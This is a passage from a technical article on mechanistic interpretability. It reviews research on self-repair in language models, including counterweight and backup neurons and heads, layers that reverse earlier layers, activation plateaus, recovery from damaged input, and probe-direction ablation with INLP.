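The result is E(λ), the contribution of r at that dose. If the margin is 2.0 in step 1 and 1.5 after the replacement, E is 0.5, so r supports the right answer. A negative E means r works against it. The core has the same value in both margins, so its own direct contribution cancels out. Components after r can still respond to the replacement, so E is a total effect, unlike the direct effects that Rushing and Nanda measured.

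Ahmad and colleagues claim that, within the range of natural activations, E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

At λ = 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so it gives r no information about which one is in the input. Whatever r still contributes, which "own" measures, must come from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ measures how strongly r depends on the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, and a unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

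For example, a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is gone, and 2.5 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). In the reversed case, it supports the right answer because it still opposes the core, which now pushes towards the wrong one.

### Why one deletion can't separate them

The table compares this counterweight with two invented units. One is also a counterweight, but with own = 2, so it contributes zero in the intact model. The other is a backup that stays at zero until half the signal is gone and then switches on.

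| Dose λ | Counterweight, own = 0.5 | Counterweight, own = 2 | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the signal raises the contribution of each of the three units by 2, so a researcher who ablates the core once and ranks later units by how much they change will rank all three equally. Recording the contributions in the intact model would distinguish the first unit from the other two, but would not distinguish those two from each other. They also match under a full reversal, and only the doses of 0.5 and −0.5 reveal the switch.

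The question in this section's title therefore has two parts: whether a unit already contributes something in the intact model, and whether it responds gradually or only after a large enough loss. A straight line shows that the response is gradual, but not whether the unit contributes in the intact model.

### Truth-related neurons in four models

Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models, testing each on 478 to 598 pairs of statements that it had judged correctly. They looked for units whose output vectors, when projected through the unembedding, strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong", including words in other languages. They fixed this list before applying any doses. One or two neurons in each model accounted for much of the verdict, and they used these as the core.

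| Model | Core neurons (layer.neuron) | Margin lost when the core is reversed | Later units with a reliable slope | Counterweights / relays | R² on held-out doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18.11065 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 / 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 28.2046, 33.4294 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 / 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.13149, 24.14758 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 / 5 | 0.90 |
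| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 20.14286, 19.8228 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 / 8 | 0.65 |

The paper describes the core as carrying more than half of the verdict. But these losses come from reversing the core's signal, which removes support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one. If the response is roughly linear, removing the signal would shrink the margin by only a little over a quarter, about half as much as reversing it.

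Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. In Gemma, a layer-38 neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.1 logits in the intact model, summed over true and false statements, and +1.1 after the researchers reversed the core. In Qwen, a layer-27 neuron that suppresses "false" went from −5.7 to −1.0, so it still opposed the verdict at λ = −1. It began to support the verdict only when the researchers pushed the core beyond its value for the opposite statement. Of the 53 units for which they compared predicted and observed sign changes, 32 changed sign beyond λ = −1, as this neuron did.

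The pretrained models contain the same counterweights before instruction tuning. In the base model, the Gemma neuron's contribution rose from −1.0 logits to +3.8 at the most extreme dose, λ = −7, close to the +4.0 in the instruction-tuned version. Post-training therefore didn't create this response, although it strengthened the opposition in the intact model.

### How well the line fits

For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to three doses, +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements but a shared slope. They then tested the line at +0.5 and −0.5, which they had not used in the fitting. The median prediction error was 9% of a unit's range of response, and the R² values in the table above come from the same test. With a single intercept for both classes, the line predicted Mistral's responses to the new doses worse than each unit's average did (R² = −0.41).

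A unit like the switching backup above would have missed the line at these half doses, so the result counts against a sharp switch in most units. But it doesn't show that the response is exactly straight. Fitting a quadratic curve to the same three doses reduced the squared error, measured in units of measurement noise, from 7,501 to 1,188, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced it to 1,929. Ahmad and colleagues report these comparisons and conclude that the curvature is real but small, since adding a quadratic term changed the typical slope by less than its standard error.

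The line also holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond that range the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines past full reversal. Many ordinary ablations have doses outside the range, so the fitted line doesn't predict their effects, even though their doses can be calculated.

If the slopes reflect fixed connections in the network, they should be visible in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's write vector aligns with each later unit's read vectors, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Units with stronger alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't indicate the sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with a unit's contribution in the intact model, between 0.68 and 0.86. The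 weights therefore help predict which units matter to the verdict, but the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

### What a straight line can hide

The design can turn a switch into a straight line. Let c be the core's class signal, +1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and imagine a later neuron with activation ReLU(−c) that pushes towards the answer "true". On a true statement at dose λ its activation is ReLU(−λ), and on the false partner it is ReLU(λ). The nested intervention replaces one with the other, so it measures

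ReLU(−λ) − ReLU(λ) = −λ.

This is a perfect counterweight with γ = −1. But on true statements the neuron is silent in the intact model and switches on only when the core crosses the midpoint. On false statements it is active from the start and opposes the verdict. It would therefore look like a dormant backup if only true statements were studied, and like a counterweight if only false ones were. Plotting the neuron's activation against the dose, separately for each class, would show the kink. A kink elsewhere in the range would also bend E(λ), so the half doses could detect it.

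Interactions between the two core neurons are another complication. If every later unit responded linearly to each core neuron, changing both would produce the sum of the separate responses. In Mistral, changing both produced more than the sum at doses of −1 and −3. Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is that when one core neuron is clamped, the free one still carries part of the signal, which is a kind of redundancy. In Gemma, the average response to changing both at −1 was 0.43 logits, slightly less than the sum of the separate responses, 0.34 and 0.13.

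The choice of units also limits the claim. All the units have readable labels at the output, and Ahmad and colleagues say the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this selection. All four models performed one task, with a single-token answer. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that the same account applies to partial recovery after researchers remove a refusal direction, but they did not test this. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it.

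### Why 4.5% and 30% don't conflict

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that changes in the final normalisation account for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Rushing and Nanda had earlier estimated around 30% of a head's direct effect. The two percentages have different denominators and come from different interventions.

When rescaling amplifies the remaining logit after an ablation, Rushing and Nanda count the increase as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues don't, because they compare two margins from the altered model, and both contain the increase. If the rescaling factor is 1.05, their measure includes only the change in r's own contribution, for example from −1 to −1.05.

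This change has the wrong sign to explain a counterweight, because multiplying a negative contribution by a positive number can't make it positive, and a factor above 1 makes the opposition stronger. Among three example neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the largest share that rescaling could explain was 4.5%, at λ = −7. At λ = −1, the largest share was 0.6%.

Rescaling also depends on the intervention, because a deletion usually shortens the residual stream but a large dose can lengthen it. In Qwen, at λ = −7, the final normalisation shrank contributions on true statements by 11% relative to the intact model. So although the 4.5% bound rules out rescaling as the reason these neurons changed sign, it doesn't contradict the evidence that rescaling repairs logits after a deletion.

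### Are GPT-2's backup heads counterweights?

The accounts come closest to direct conflict in GPT-2 small, where Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant heads that ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues tested many of the same heads on indirect object identification, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten documented heads are in later layers, so changing the core can affect them.

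Seven of these ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, the third name mover (10.0), and the negative name mover 10.7. Head 10.7 was the strongest, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head. Its slope is almost three times the sum of the five backups' slopes. Two other backups had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

The remaining head, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response: its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 responds to the core mostly through 10.7, so they added 10.7 to the core and clamped all three heads. The response of 11.10 then became almost linear, and the R² of the linear fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. This supports their explanation, although they added 10.7 only after seeing the curved response.

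The count of seven depends somewhat on how the fit is done. If the fit leaves out the intact model, two of the reachable heads lose their reliable slopes, and a head in layer 8, which the core can't affect, gains one. If the fit instead uses the same comparison as in the four larger models, all ten reachable heads have reliable slopes, but the predictions for the half doses are less accurate. Mean ablation of these name movers also lands outside the tested range for 40% of pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9.

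Much of the apparent conflict with the dormant-backup account comes from the word "oppose". The eight backups' combined contribution already favors the right name in the intact model, and it grows when the name movers are removed. The backups can therefore be counterweights in the technical sense without opposing the answer as a group, because a negative slope requires only that a unit's contribution rises as the core's signal falls.

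A head can follow the law even if it is completely dormant in the intact model. In the constructed example from Gong and colleagues, the backup's effect is proportional to 1 − q, where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. If we let q take values in between, the effect is a straight line in q with own = 1 and γ = −1, and it is zero in the intact model, where q = 1. One of the Mistral neurons is close to this case. Its fitted line has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 with the signal removed and 0.188 with it reversed.

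If backup heads switch on only after a failure, slightly weakening the name movers should produce no response, but if they always act as a counterweight, they should respond in proportion to the loss. The evidence so far favours a gradual response. In GPT-2 small, the predictions for the half doses were typically within a quarter of a standard error. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' contribution grew as they removed more of the name movers, although removing whole heads is a coarse way to vary the loss. Ahmad and colleagues use "genuine gating" for a unit that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation, and they say their results don't rule it out elsewhere.

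### Both kinds of response in one model

Gupta and colleagues measured both weakening suppression and rising support. In the intact GPT-2 XL, the heads that suppress the right name lowered its margin by 0.41 logits. When the researchers ablated the ten heads that most strongly promote the right name, this suppression weakened by 0.32 logits, and the net contribution of all other heads and MLP layers rose by 0.51. When they ablated twenty or more heads, the other contributions rose by at least twice as much as suppression weakened.

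The 0.51 includes surviving heads that already promoted the right name and now do so more strongly, so it doesn't establish that half the repair came from dormant backups. Some of these heads may be counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' sense, and a single ablation can't show whether they responded gradually.

The same study found that later components can compensate for a head even when it isn't deleted. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten name-promoting heads at 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the margin fell by only 0.54.

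The share of compensation that comes from existing suppression depends on the model. When Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, reduced suppression offset about 73% of the loss in Pythia-410M but only about 10% in Pythia-12B.

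## Following a change through later layers

Researchers can freeze a backup head or measure its response only if they know which head to look at. They can avoid this requirement by recording the whole residual stream after every layer in a clean run and an altered run, then following the difference between the two.

Let h be the clean stream after some layer, h′ the altered stream after the same layer, and δ = h′ − h. The next layer adds a contribution c to the clean stream and c′ to the altered one, so

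δ after the next layer = δ + (c′ − c).

If the layer doesn't respond to the change, c′ equals c and δ stays the same. A change in the residual stream therefore shrinks only if some later component responds to it with output that cancels at least part of it.

Four measurements are useful after each layer:

- the projection δ·v, where v is the changed direction, which gives the amount of the original change that remains along v
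- the relative distance, |δ| ÷ |h|, which covers changes in every direction
- the cosine similarity between h′ and h, which is 1 if the two streams point the same way
- the change in the output, such as a difference in logits or a KL divergence.

The first three describe one token position. Attention heads can copy a change to later positions, so a full comparison has to include those too.

| Pattern over the layers | What it suggests | What it can't prove |
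|---|---|---|
| δ stays constant | Later layers ignore the change | That no later component would need v after another removal |
| δ·v and \|δ\| both fall to about 0 | Later layers cancel an added vector, or write a removed one again | That a component responds to v in particular |
| δ·v falls but \|δ\| doesn't | Later layers reroute the change into other directions | That the new directions carry the same information |
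| δ persists but the output doesn't change | Other changes compensate, or the output doesn't depend on v | Which of the two happened |
| \|δ\| stays constant but \|δ\| ÷ \|h\| falls | The stream has grown and diluted the change | That any component corrected it |

In the three-coordinate toy network, removing a gives δ = (−1, 0, 0), and the neuron brings it back to (0, 0, 0). Removing n gives (0, 0, −1), and removing b gives (0, −1, 0). Both of these changes persist, even though b is a dormant backup. Tracking can therefore distinguish a from n without a partner or a frozen neuron, but it can't distinguish b from n.

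Dilution is easy to mistake for recovery. Suppose we add a vector of length 2 at right angles to a stream of length 10. The relative distance is 20% and the cosine is 0.981. If later layers do not respond to the vector but extend the stream to a length of 40, the relative distance falls to 5% and the cosine rises to 0.999. Later components then receive a weaker signal, because a normalisation step rescales the stream before they read it, but none of them has compensated for the change.

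### Layers that undo the previous layer

In many models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the contribution of every whole layer on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. The reversal between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

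If two contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote. This is large for vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the size of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, because the cosine of two such random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. A negative cosine could also arise without any interaction if one layer wrote much the same vector on every text and the next wrote its opposite. Patrawala and colleagues therefore compared the result with a baseline of outputs drawn independently from the two layers, and a typical negative cosine was still about three standard deviations from that baseline.

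Most of the reversal seems to come from the MLP blocks. Their outputs tend to oppose those of both the previous MLP and the attention block before them, while attention outputs tend to reinforce one another.

Training creates the pattern. In OLMo 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training. By 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared between middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it the same way during pretraining, so neither the architecture alone nor later fine-tuning explains it.

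To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors from 0 to 2. With larger factors, the next layer opposed the contribution more, and the cosine changed almost linearly, much like the single-unit responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured. When a factor of 0 removed the contribution, the next layer wrote in the missing direction instead of against it, so the cosine became positive, most strongly in early layers.

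How much of the missing contribution the next layer replaces depends on the length of its output as well as the cosine between the two. If the cosine is 0.1 and the output is half as long as the missing contribution, the layer replaces only 5% of it. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that extreme factors put the model in states that don't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may come from self-repair unrelated to the ordinary reversals.

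### Which parts of a contribution survive

A layer could shrink everything the previous layer wrote by the same fraction, or it could remove some parts and leave others alone. Patrawala and colleagues investigated this with the layer's Jacobian matrix, J. If the layer's input changes by a small vector Δ, its output changes by about JΔ, and the stream after the layer changes by about Δ + JΔ.

They then averaged J with its transpose and computed the eigenvectors of the result. For a unit eigenvector q with eigenvalue λ, the layer's response to q has a component of exactly λ along q. The stream therefore keeps 1 + λ of a small change along q:

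- at λ = −1, the layer removes the change completely
- at λ = 0, it leaves the change as it was
- at λ = 0.5, it increases the change by half.

For 50 cases in which one layer clearly opposed the previous one, they took the 50 eigenvectors with the largest shares of the earlier contribution. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the layer removed some parts almost completely and strengthened others. In 50 cases without opposition, most eigenvalues were near 0. These results are evidence against uniform shrinking, although the 50 eigenvectors covered only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance.

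An eigenvalue of 0 isn't enough to call a direction null, even for that one layer. Suppose that, in two dimensions, J rotates every change by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) produces a response of (0, 1) and (0, 1) produces (−1, 0). Averaging J with its transpose gives a matrix of zeros, so every eigenvalue is 0, yet the layer responds to each change with an equally large change in another direction. The analysis detects cancellation and reinforcement along the same direction, but it can miss this kind of rerouting. To show that the layer doesn't respond to q, one would need to check that the whole vector Jq is close to zero.

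Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", where an early layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They say they haven't tested this hypothesis. It fits their finding that numbers, dates and punctuation undergo more reversals than common English words, but other explanations would too.

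The reversals affect how to interpret an ablation, whatever causes them. If the next layer would have removed a direction anyway, ablating it just before that layer may have little effect downstream, as in the erasure case of McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the negative cosines, which Patrawala and colleagues suggest may be due to dropout in their designs. This absence isn't evidence that a model lacks compensation. GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads of any model, so a model can compensate for missing heads without systematic reversals between adjacent layers. An average over whole layers and all kinds of text would also probably miss a few heads that matter mostly when a sentence requires copying a name.

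### Attenuation or dilution

Several groups have reported that the residual stream recovers after a disturbance. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Detecting the Disturbance* that the network "actively attenuates perturbations". They added a vector for a concept, such as "origami", to the stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the tokens of one sentence, then compared the altered stream with the clean one. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

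The cosine is weak evidence for this conclusion, since dilution would also bring it back towards 1. The projection is better evidence because it isn't divided by the length of the stream. A falling projection means that later components wrote against the added vector. It doesn't show that the change as a whole disappeared, because δ could have moved into other directions.

Their other experiments suggest that at least part of it did move. When they injected the vector at layer 2, attention from the final token to the affected sentence increased enough that the sentence could be identified out of five from any head in layer 3. By layer 20, the stream at the final token predicted the correct sentence number 72% of the time. So while the projection onto the vector was decaying, information about the injection had reached another token and influenced the answer.

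The model couldn't locate injections made in later layers, which Hahami and colleagues attribute partly to attenuation. But a late injection passes through fewer layers that could attenuate it. They also mention that fewer layers remain to pass on the information, which seems a better explanation. They used the same injection strengths at every depth, so if the residual stream has a larger norm in later layers, a late injection also starts out smaller relative to it.

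*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, August 2026) measured attenuation and dilution separately. It used merged models, each made by adding the weight changes from two fine-tuning runs to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhu shifted the residual stream at the last token of code prompts by vectors of equal length in four directions, then measured the distance from the unshifted run.

By the output, the distance had grown to between 1.1 and 3.1 times the original shift. The stream had grown by 2.5 to 4.7 times, so the relative distance usually fell. A plot of relative distance alone would have looked like recovery, although none of the shifts had shrunk.

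One of the four directions was the merge's cross-term. To calculate it, Zhu ran the same prompt through the base model, the two fine-tuned models and the merged model, and computed

cross-term = merged state − first fine-tuned state − second fine-tuned state + base state.

The cross-term is the part of the merged state that the two separate fine-tunings don't add up to. Before running the experiment, Zhu predicted that the model would correct shifts that erase the cross-term more strongly than perpendicular shifts. The prediction failed in all three training seeds. Erasing the cross-term left as large a relative distance as doubling it, while a random shift left about half as much. Since the distance depended on direction, the growth of the residual stream doesn't fully explain the results, but there was no sign that the model specifically corrected the erasure.

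Zhu's result doesn't refute the attenuation that Hahami and colleagues found. Zhu studied different models and measured total distance, while Hahami and colleagues measured the projection onto the added vector. Both results can hold if later layers write against the original direction while the change grows in other directions. Checking whether this happens would require taking both measurements on the same run.

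Zhu also erased the cross-term at one depth, recomputed it at the end of the network, and found that it had returned.

| Depth of the change (of 28 blocks) | Relative distance left at the output | Length of the cross-term after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26–53% | 99% |
| 14 | 51–71% | 94% |
| 20 | 79–102% | 84% |

After erasure at depth 8, the new cross-term pointed in almost the same direction as the old one (cosine 0.99), but the stream as a whole never returned to its original path. Zhu concludes that later blocks regenerate the cross-term from the parts of the computation that the erasure hadn't touched. The regrowth also affected the output. Erasing the cross-term at depths 3 and 8 barely changed Zhu's measure of interference in the output, while erasing it at depths 20 and 25 produced nearly the entire effect.

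*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduced computational faults into the layers of three language models and found a similar dependence on depth, with faults in early and middle layers doing less harm than faults in the final layers. The paper calls this a natural self-correction effect and attributes it to nonlinear activations and residual connections. But earlier faults also have more layers after them that can dilute their effect, so the smaller harm at the output doesn't establish that later layers corrected them.

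### Removing a direction once or at every layer

After researchers remove a direction at one layer, its projection can rise again in later layers whether or not those layers are compensating, so only a comparison with the clean run can show compensation. Suppose that each of ten layers adds 1 to the projection on v, and we remove v after the fifth, which sets the projection to 0. If the later layers write exactly what they always do, the projection reaches 5 by the end, compared with 10 in the clean run, so δ·v stays at −5. If they also replace what we removed, the projection reaches 10 and δ·v returns to 0.

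Projecting the direction out after every layer can keep later layers from restoring it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The prompts asked for something mildly at odds with the model's trained values, such as the wrong tone for an ordinary situation, and the model sometimes responded with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The direction was the difference in average layer-40 activations between the prompts that led to such questions and the rest.

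Jalal-Kamali split 100 prompts into two halves, fitted the direction on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The table gives the number of test prompts, out of 50, on which the model asked a question.

| Test half | Nothing removed | Fitted direction removed at all 80 layers | Random direction removed at all 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 | 5 | 23 |

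The directions fitted to the two halves of the data were much the same, with a cosine of 0.82. The experiment shows that the behaviour depends heavily on this direction, but not how much later layers would have rewritten after a single removal. Jalal-Kamali didn't test a single removal and relied on earlier work to justify using all 80.

The random direction is a useful but lenient control. Removing it changed the wording of 42 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, so it had some effect. But in a stream with 8,192 coordinates, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1% of the vector's length. The component along the fitted direction, which separates the two kinds of prompt, is probably larger. If so, removing it changed the activations more. A stricter control would remove other directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along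 the fitted one.

Removing a direction at one layer tests whether the output depends on the component present at that layer, whereas removing it at every layer tests whether the output depends on anything written along that direction anywhere in the network, including by layers that use it for some other purpose. An effect of removing it at every layer therefore can't be attributed to layer 40, even though the direction came from there.

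If removing the component along v at every layer leaves the model's output unchanged, that is stronger evidence of disuse than the same result from a single removal, because no later layer can pass on the missing component. Model components can still compensate by writing in other directions, and the same information may exist elsewhere within a layer. Tracking δ·v does not help here because the intervention fixes h′·v at 0. Researchers would instead have to record what each layer writes along v just before removing it, and compare that with the clean run.

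### Small changes that disappear and large ones that don't

Later layers often suppress small changes in an activation but not larger ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved in steps from one prompt's activation after the first layer to another's. The output barely changed within a region around an activation, then changed sharply at a boundary. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of gates in the network switched sign along the way. The regions developed during training, and prompts with different meanings tended to lie in different regions.

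The linear responses that Patrawala and colleagues measured can't produce a plateau by themselves. If a layer removes 80% of every change, a change of size 1 shrinks to 0.2 and a change of size 10 shrinks to 2, so the output still changes in proportion. A plateau requires the suppression to weaken as the change grows. Patrawala and colleagues found a hint of this when they amplified a contribution to more than twice its normal size and the next layer's opposition began to diminish.

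Plateaus also seem to build up over many layers. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Shinkle and Heimersheim showed in 2025 that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. The 2026 paper examines whether the suppression depends on the direction. It rotates an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, and takes the median response over 30 short prompts. Its controls include differences between randomly paired activations, which resemble real variation in the stream but don't represent any particular concept.

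Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B suggest that direction matters. For example, rotating activations towards the difference between English and Mandarin text produced a response at much smaller angles than rotating them towards random directions. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones. If this holds up, a response at a small angle is some evidence that a model uses a direction. A response that appears only at larger angles is harder to interpret, because the model might still use the direction in other contexts.

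Removing the projection onto v also rotates the activation by arcsin κ, where κ is the cosine between v and the activation. For κ = 0.1 this is less than 6 degrees, which may leave the activation on its plateau, while for κ = 0.58, the average that Dang and Ngo reported for one refusal direction, it is about 35 degrees. A null result from a small rotation is therefore weak evidence of what a larger one would do. The sign of the change may also matter. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse autoencoder feature did significantly more damage than doubling it.

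The results also depend on where the change starts. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026) compares real activations with synthetic ones. Between real activations it finds barriers, where a small change in angle produces a large change in the output. Synthetic activations generally share a single region without such barriers. Later layers may therefore suppress the effect of an ablation differently when it moves the stream to an artificial state than when it keeps the stream near real activations.

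An output plateau may exist because later components don't respond to a small change, as when a ReLU stays at 0, or because they respond and cancel it. Following |δ| helps separate these cases. If nothing responds, the residual stream carries the full change to the last layer, so a shrinking |δ| indicates cancellation.

### Recovering from damaged text

Models can also compensate for damage in the input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and studied the cases where a model still gave the right answer. They trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only undamaged sequences in training. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on question answering.

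To locate the recovery, they used denoising, which restores the activations at some positions, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

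The shift suggests that the model takes information from the surrounding context and no longer depends on the damaged positions. However, information also has to reach the last position when the model answers incorrectly, so the shift alone doesn't demonstrate recovery. Comparing successes with failures is more informative. In the ten-layer model, the cosine between the damaged and clean runs at the last position stayed around 0.95 when the model recovered, but fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it failed.

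In the larger models, cosine similarity to the clean run predicted success less reliably. Successful and failed runs often had about the same similarity, especially after mild damage, and a linear classifier trained on the full activation predicted success better. So an activation can be close to the clean one and still lack what the model needs to answer correctly.

Garg and Beck also moved the activation at the last position in steps from its clean value to its damaged value. A linear approximation was accurate over the first quarter of the distance for both successes and failures, but over the full distance it was much less accurate for the failures. This resembles crossing a plateau's boundary, although the test measures curvature, not flatness.

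This kind of recovery may not require any component that responds to damage. Each step in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 shows the same rule, so a model that reads many positions can lose a few and still find it. As in the bottle example, the input overdetermines the answer. Garg and Beck found that removing attention heads from any one layer, up to all eight, left accuracy close to normal on average across layers. That is consistent with a computation spread over several layers, though the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal.

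Training on corrupted sequences makes recovery more robust. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned the ten-layer model on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, it still answered correctly half the time at a corruption rate of 90%. The original model reached that accuracy only up to a rate of 40%, even though it had seen no corrupted sequences in training.

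## Information that survives in the same layer

Garg and Beck's models still worked when several numbers were missing from a sequence because the rule could still be inferred from the rest. An activation vector can be similarly redundant if it holds two copies of a variable along different directions. Removing one copy can then leave the output unchanged even if no later layer compensates.

### What a probe's direction misses

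A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations at one layer to predict some variable, such as whether a word is a noun. For a variable with two values, the probe predicts from the sign of h·w + b, where h is the activation vector and the probe learns w and b. An accurate probe shows that the variable is readable from that layer, but not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore often remove the component along w from the activations while the model runs, and measure how far the model's accuracy on the task falls. They commonly conclude that the model needs the variable if accuracy falls a lot, and that it doesn't if accuracy stays the same.

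*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe then always receives 0, but a new probe trained on the edited activations reads y perfectly from the second coordinate, without any later layer having to recompute it.

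If later layers read only the second coordinate, ablating the first doesn't change the output. This correctly shows that the first coordinate is a null direction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't use y. If later layers read only the first coordinate, the output fails even though y is still in the layer. The failure shows that the model depends on that direction, but not that it would fail whenever y is stored somewhere else.

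Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, had described the same problem in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They estimated how much information its fourth-layer activations carry about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. One half of the coordinates carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the other half 2.6, and all of them together only 2.7, so the halves largely repeat each other. They then trained probes with random coordinates masked, which pushes a probe to use every copy of the information. In some fine-tuned models, ordinary probes had suggested that syntax played no role, but edits based on the new probes changed the output.

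### Refitting the probe

Jiang's check is to train a new probe on the activations after the edit. If it is as accurate as the old one, the edit didn't remove the variable. Jiang ran this check on three tasks:

- In Parity, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- In S₃, each token is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the model predicts which of the six possible arrangements results so far.
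- In Dyck-2, the model reads two types of bracket and predicts how many are still open, from 0 to 10.

The main models had four layers and 128 coordinates, with four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture. One architecture was a transformer. The others (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU) carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

In the transformer's first layer on Dyck-2, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the edit and after refitting. In Mamba's last layer on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained models, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba models on Parity. A probe for K classes reads K − 1 independent directions, and removing all of them at once didn't erase the variable either.

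### Removing direction after direction

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to hide attributes such as gender from classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the activations.
2. Project out the directions the classifier reads.
3. Train another classifier on what remains, and project out its directions too.
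4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing, or until a set limit.
5. Apply the combined projection while the model runs, and measure the effect on the task.

For h = (y, y), a probe that reads one coordinate at a time needs two rounds.

Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they contain, so Jiang also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The measure of harm is

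relative loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance).

If accuracy falls from 98% to 64% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the relative loss is 34 ÷ 48, or 0.71. The table gives the averages for the transformers, including Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the same tasks with four seeds. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model and task | Layer | Directions removed | New probe afterwards (chance) | Loss, INLP | Loss, random subspace |
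|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Parity | 3 | 96 of 128 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
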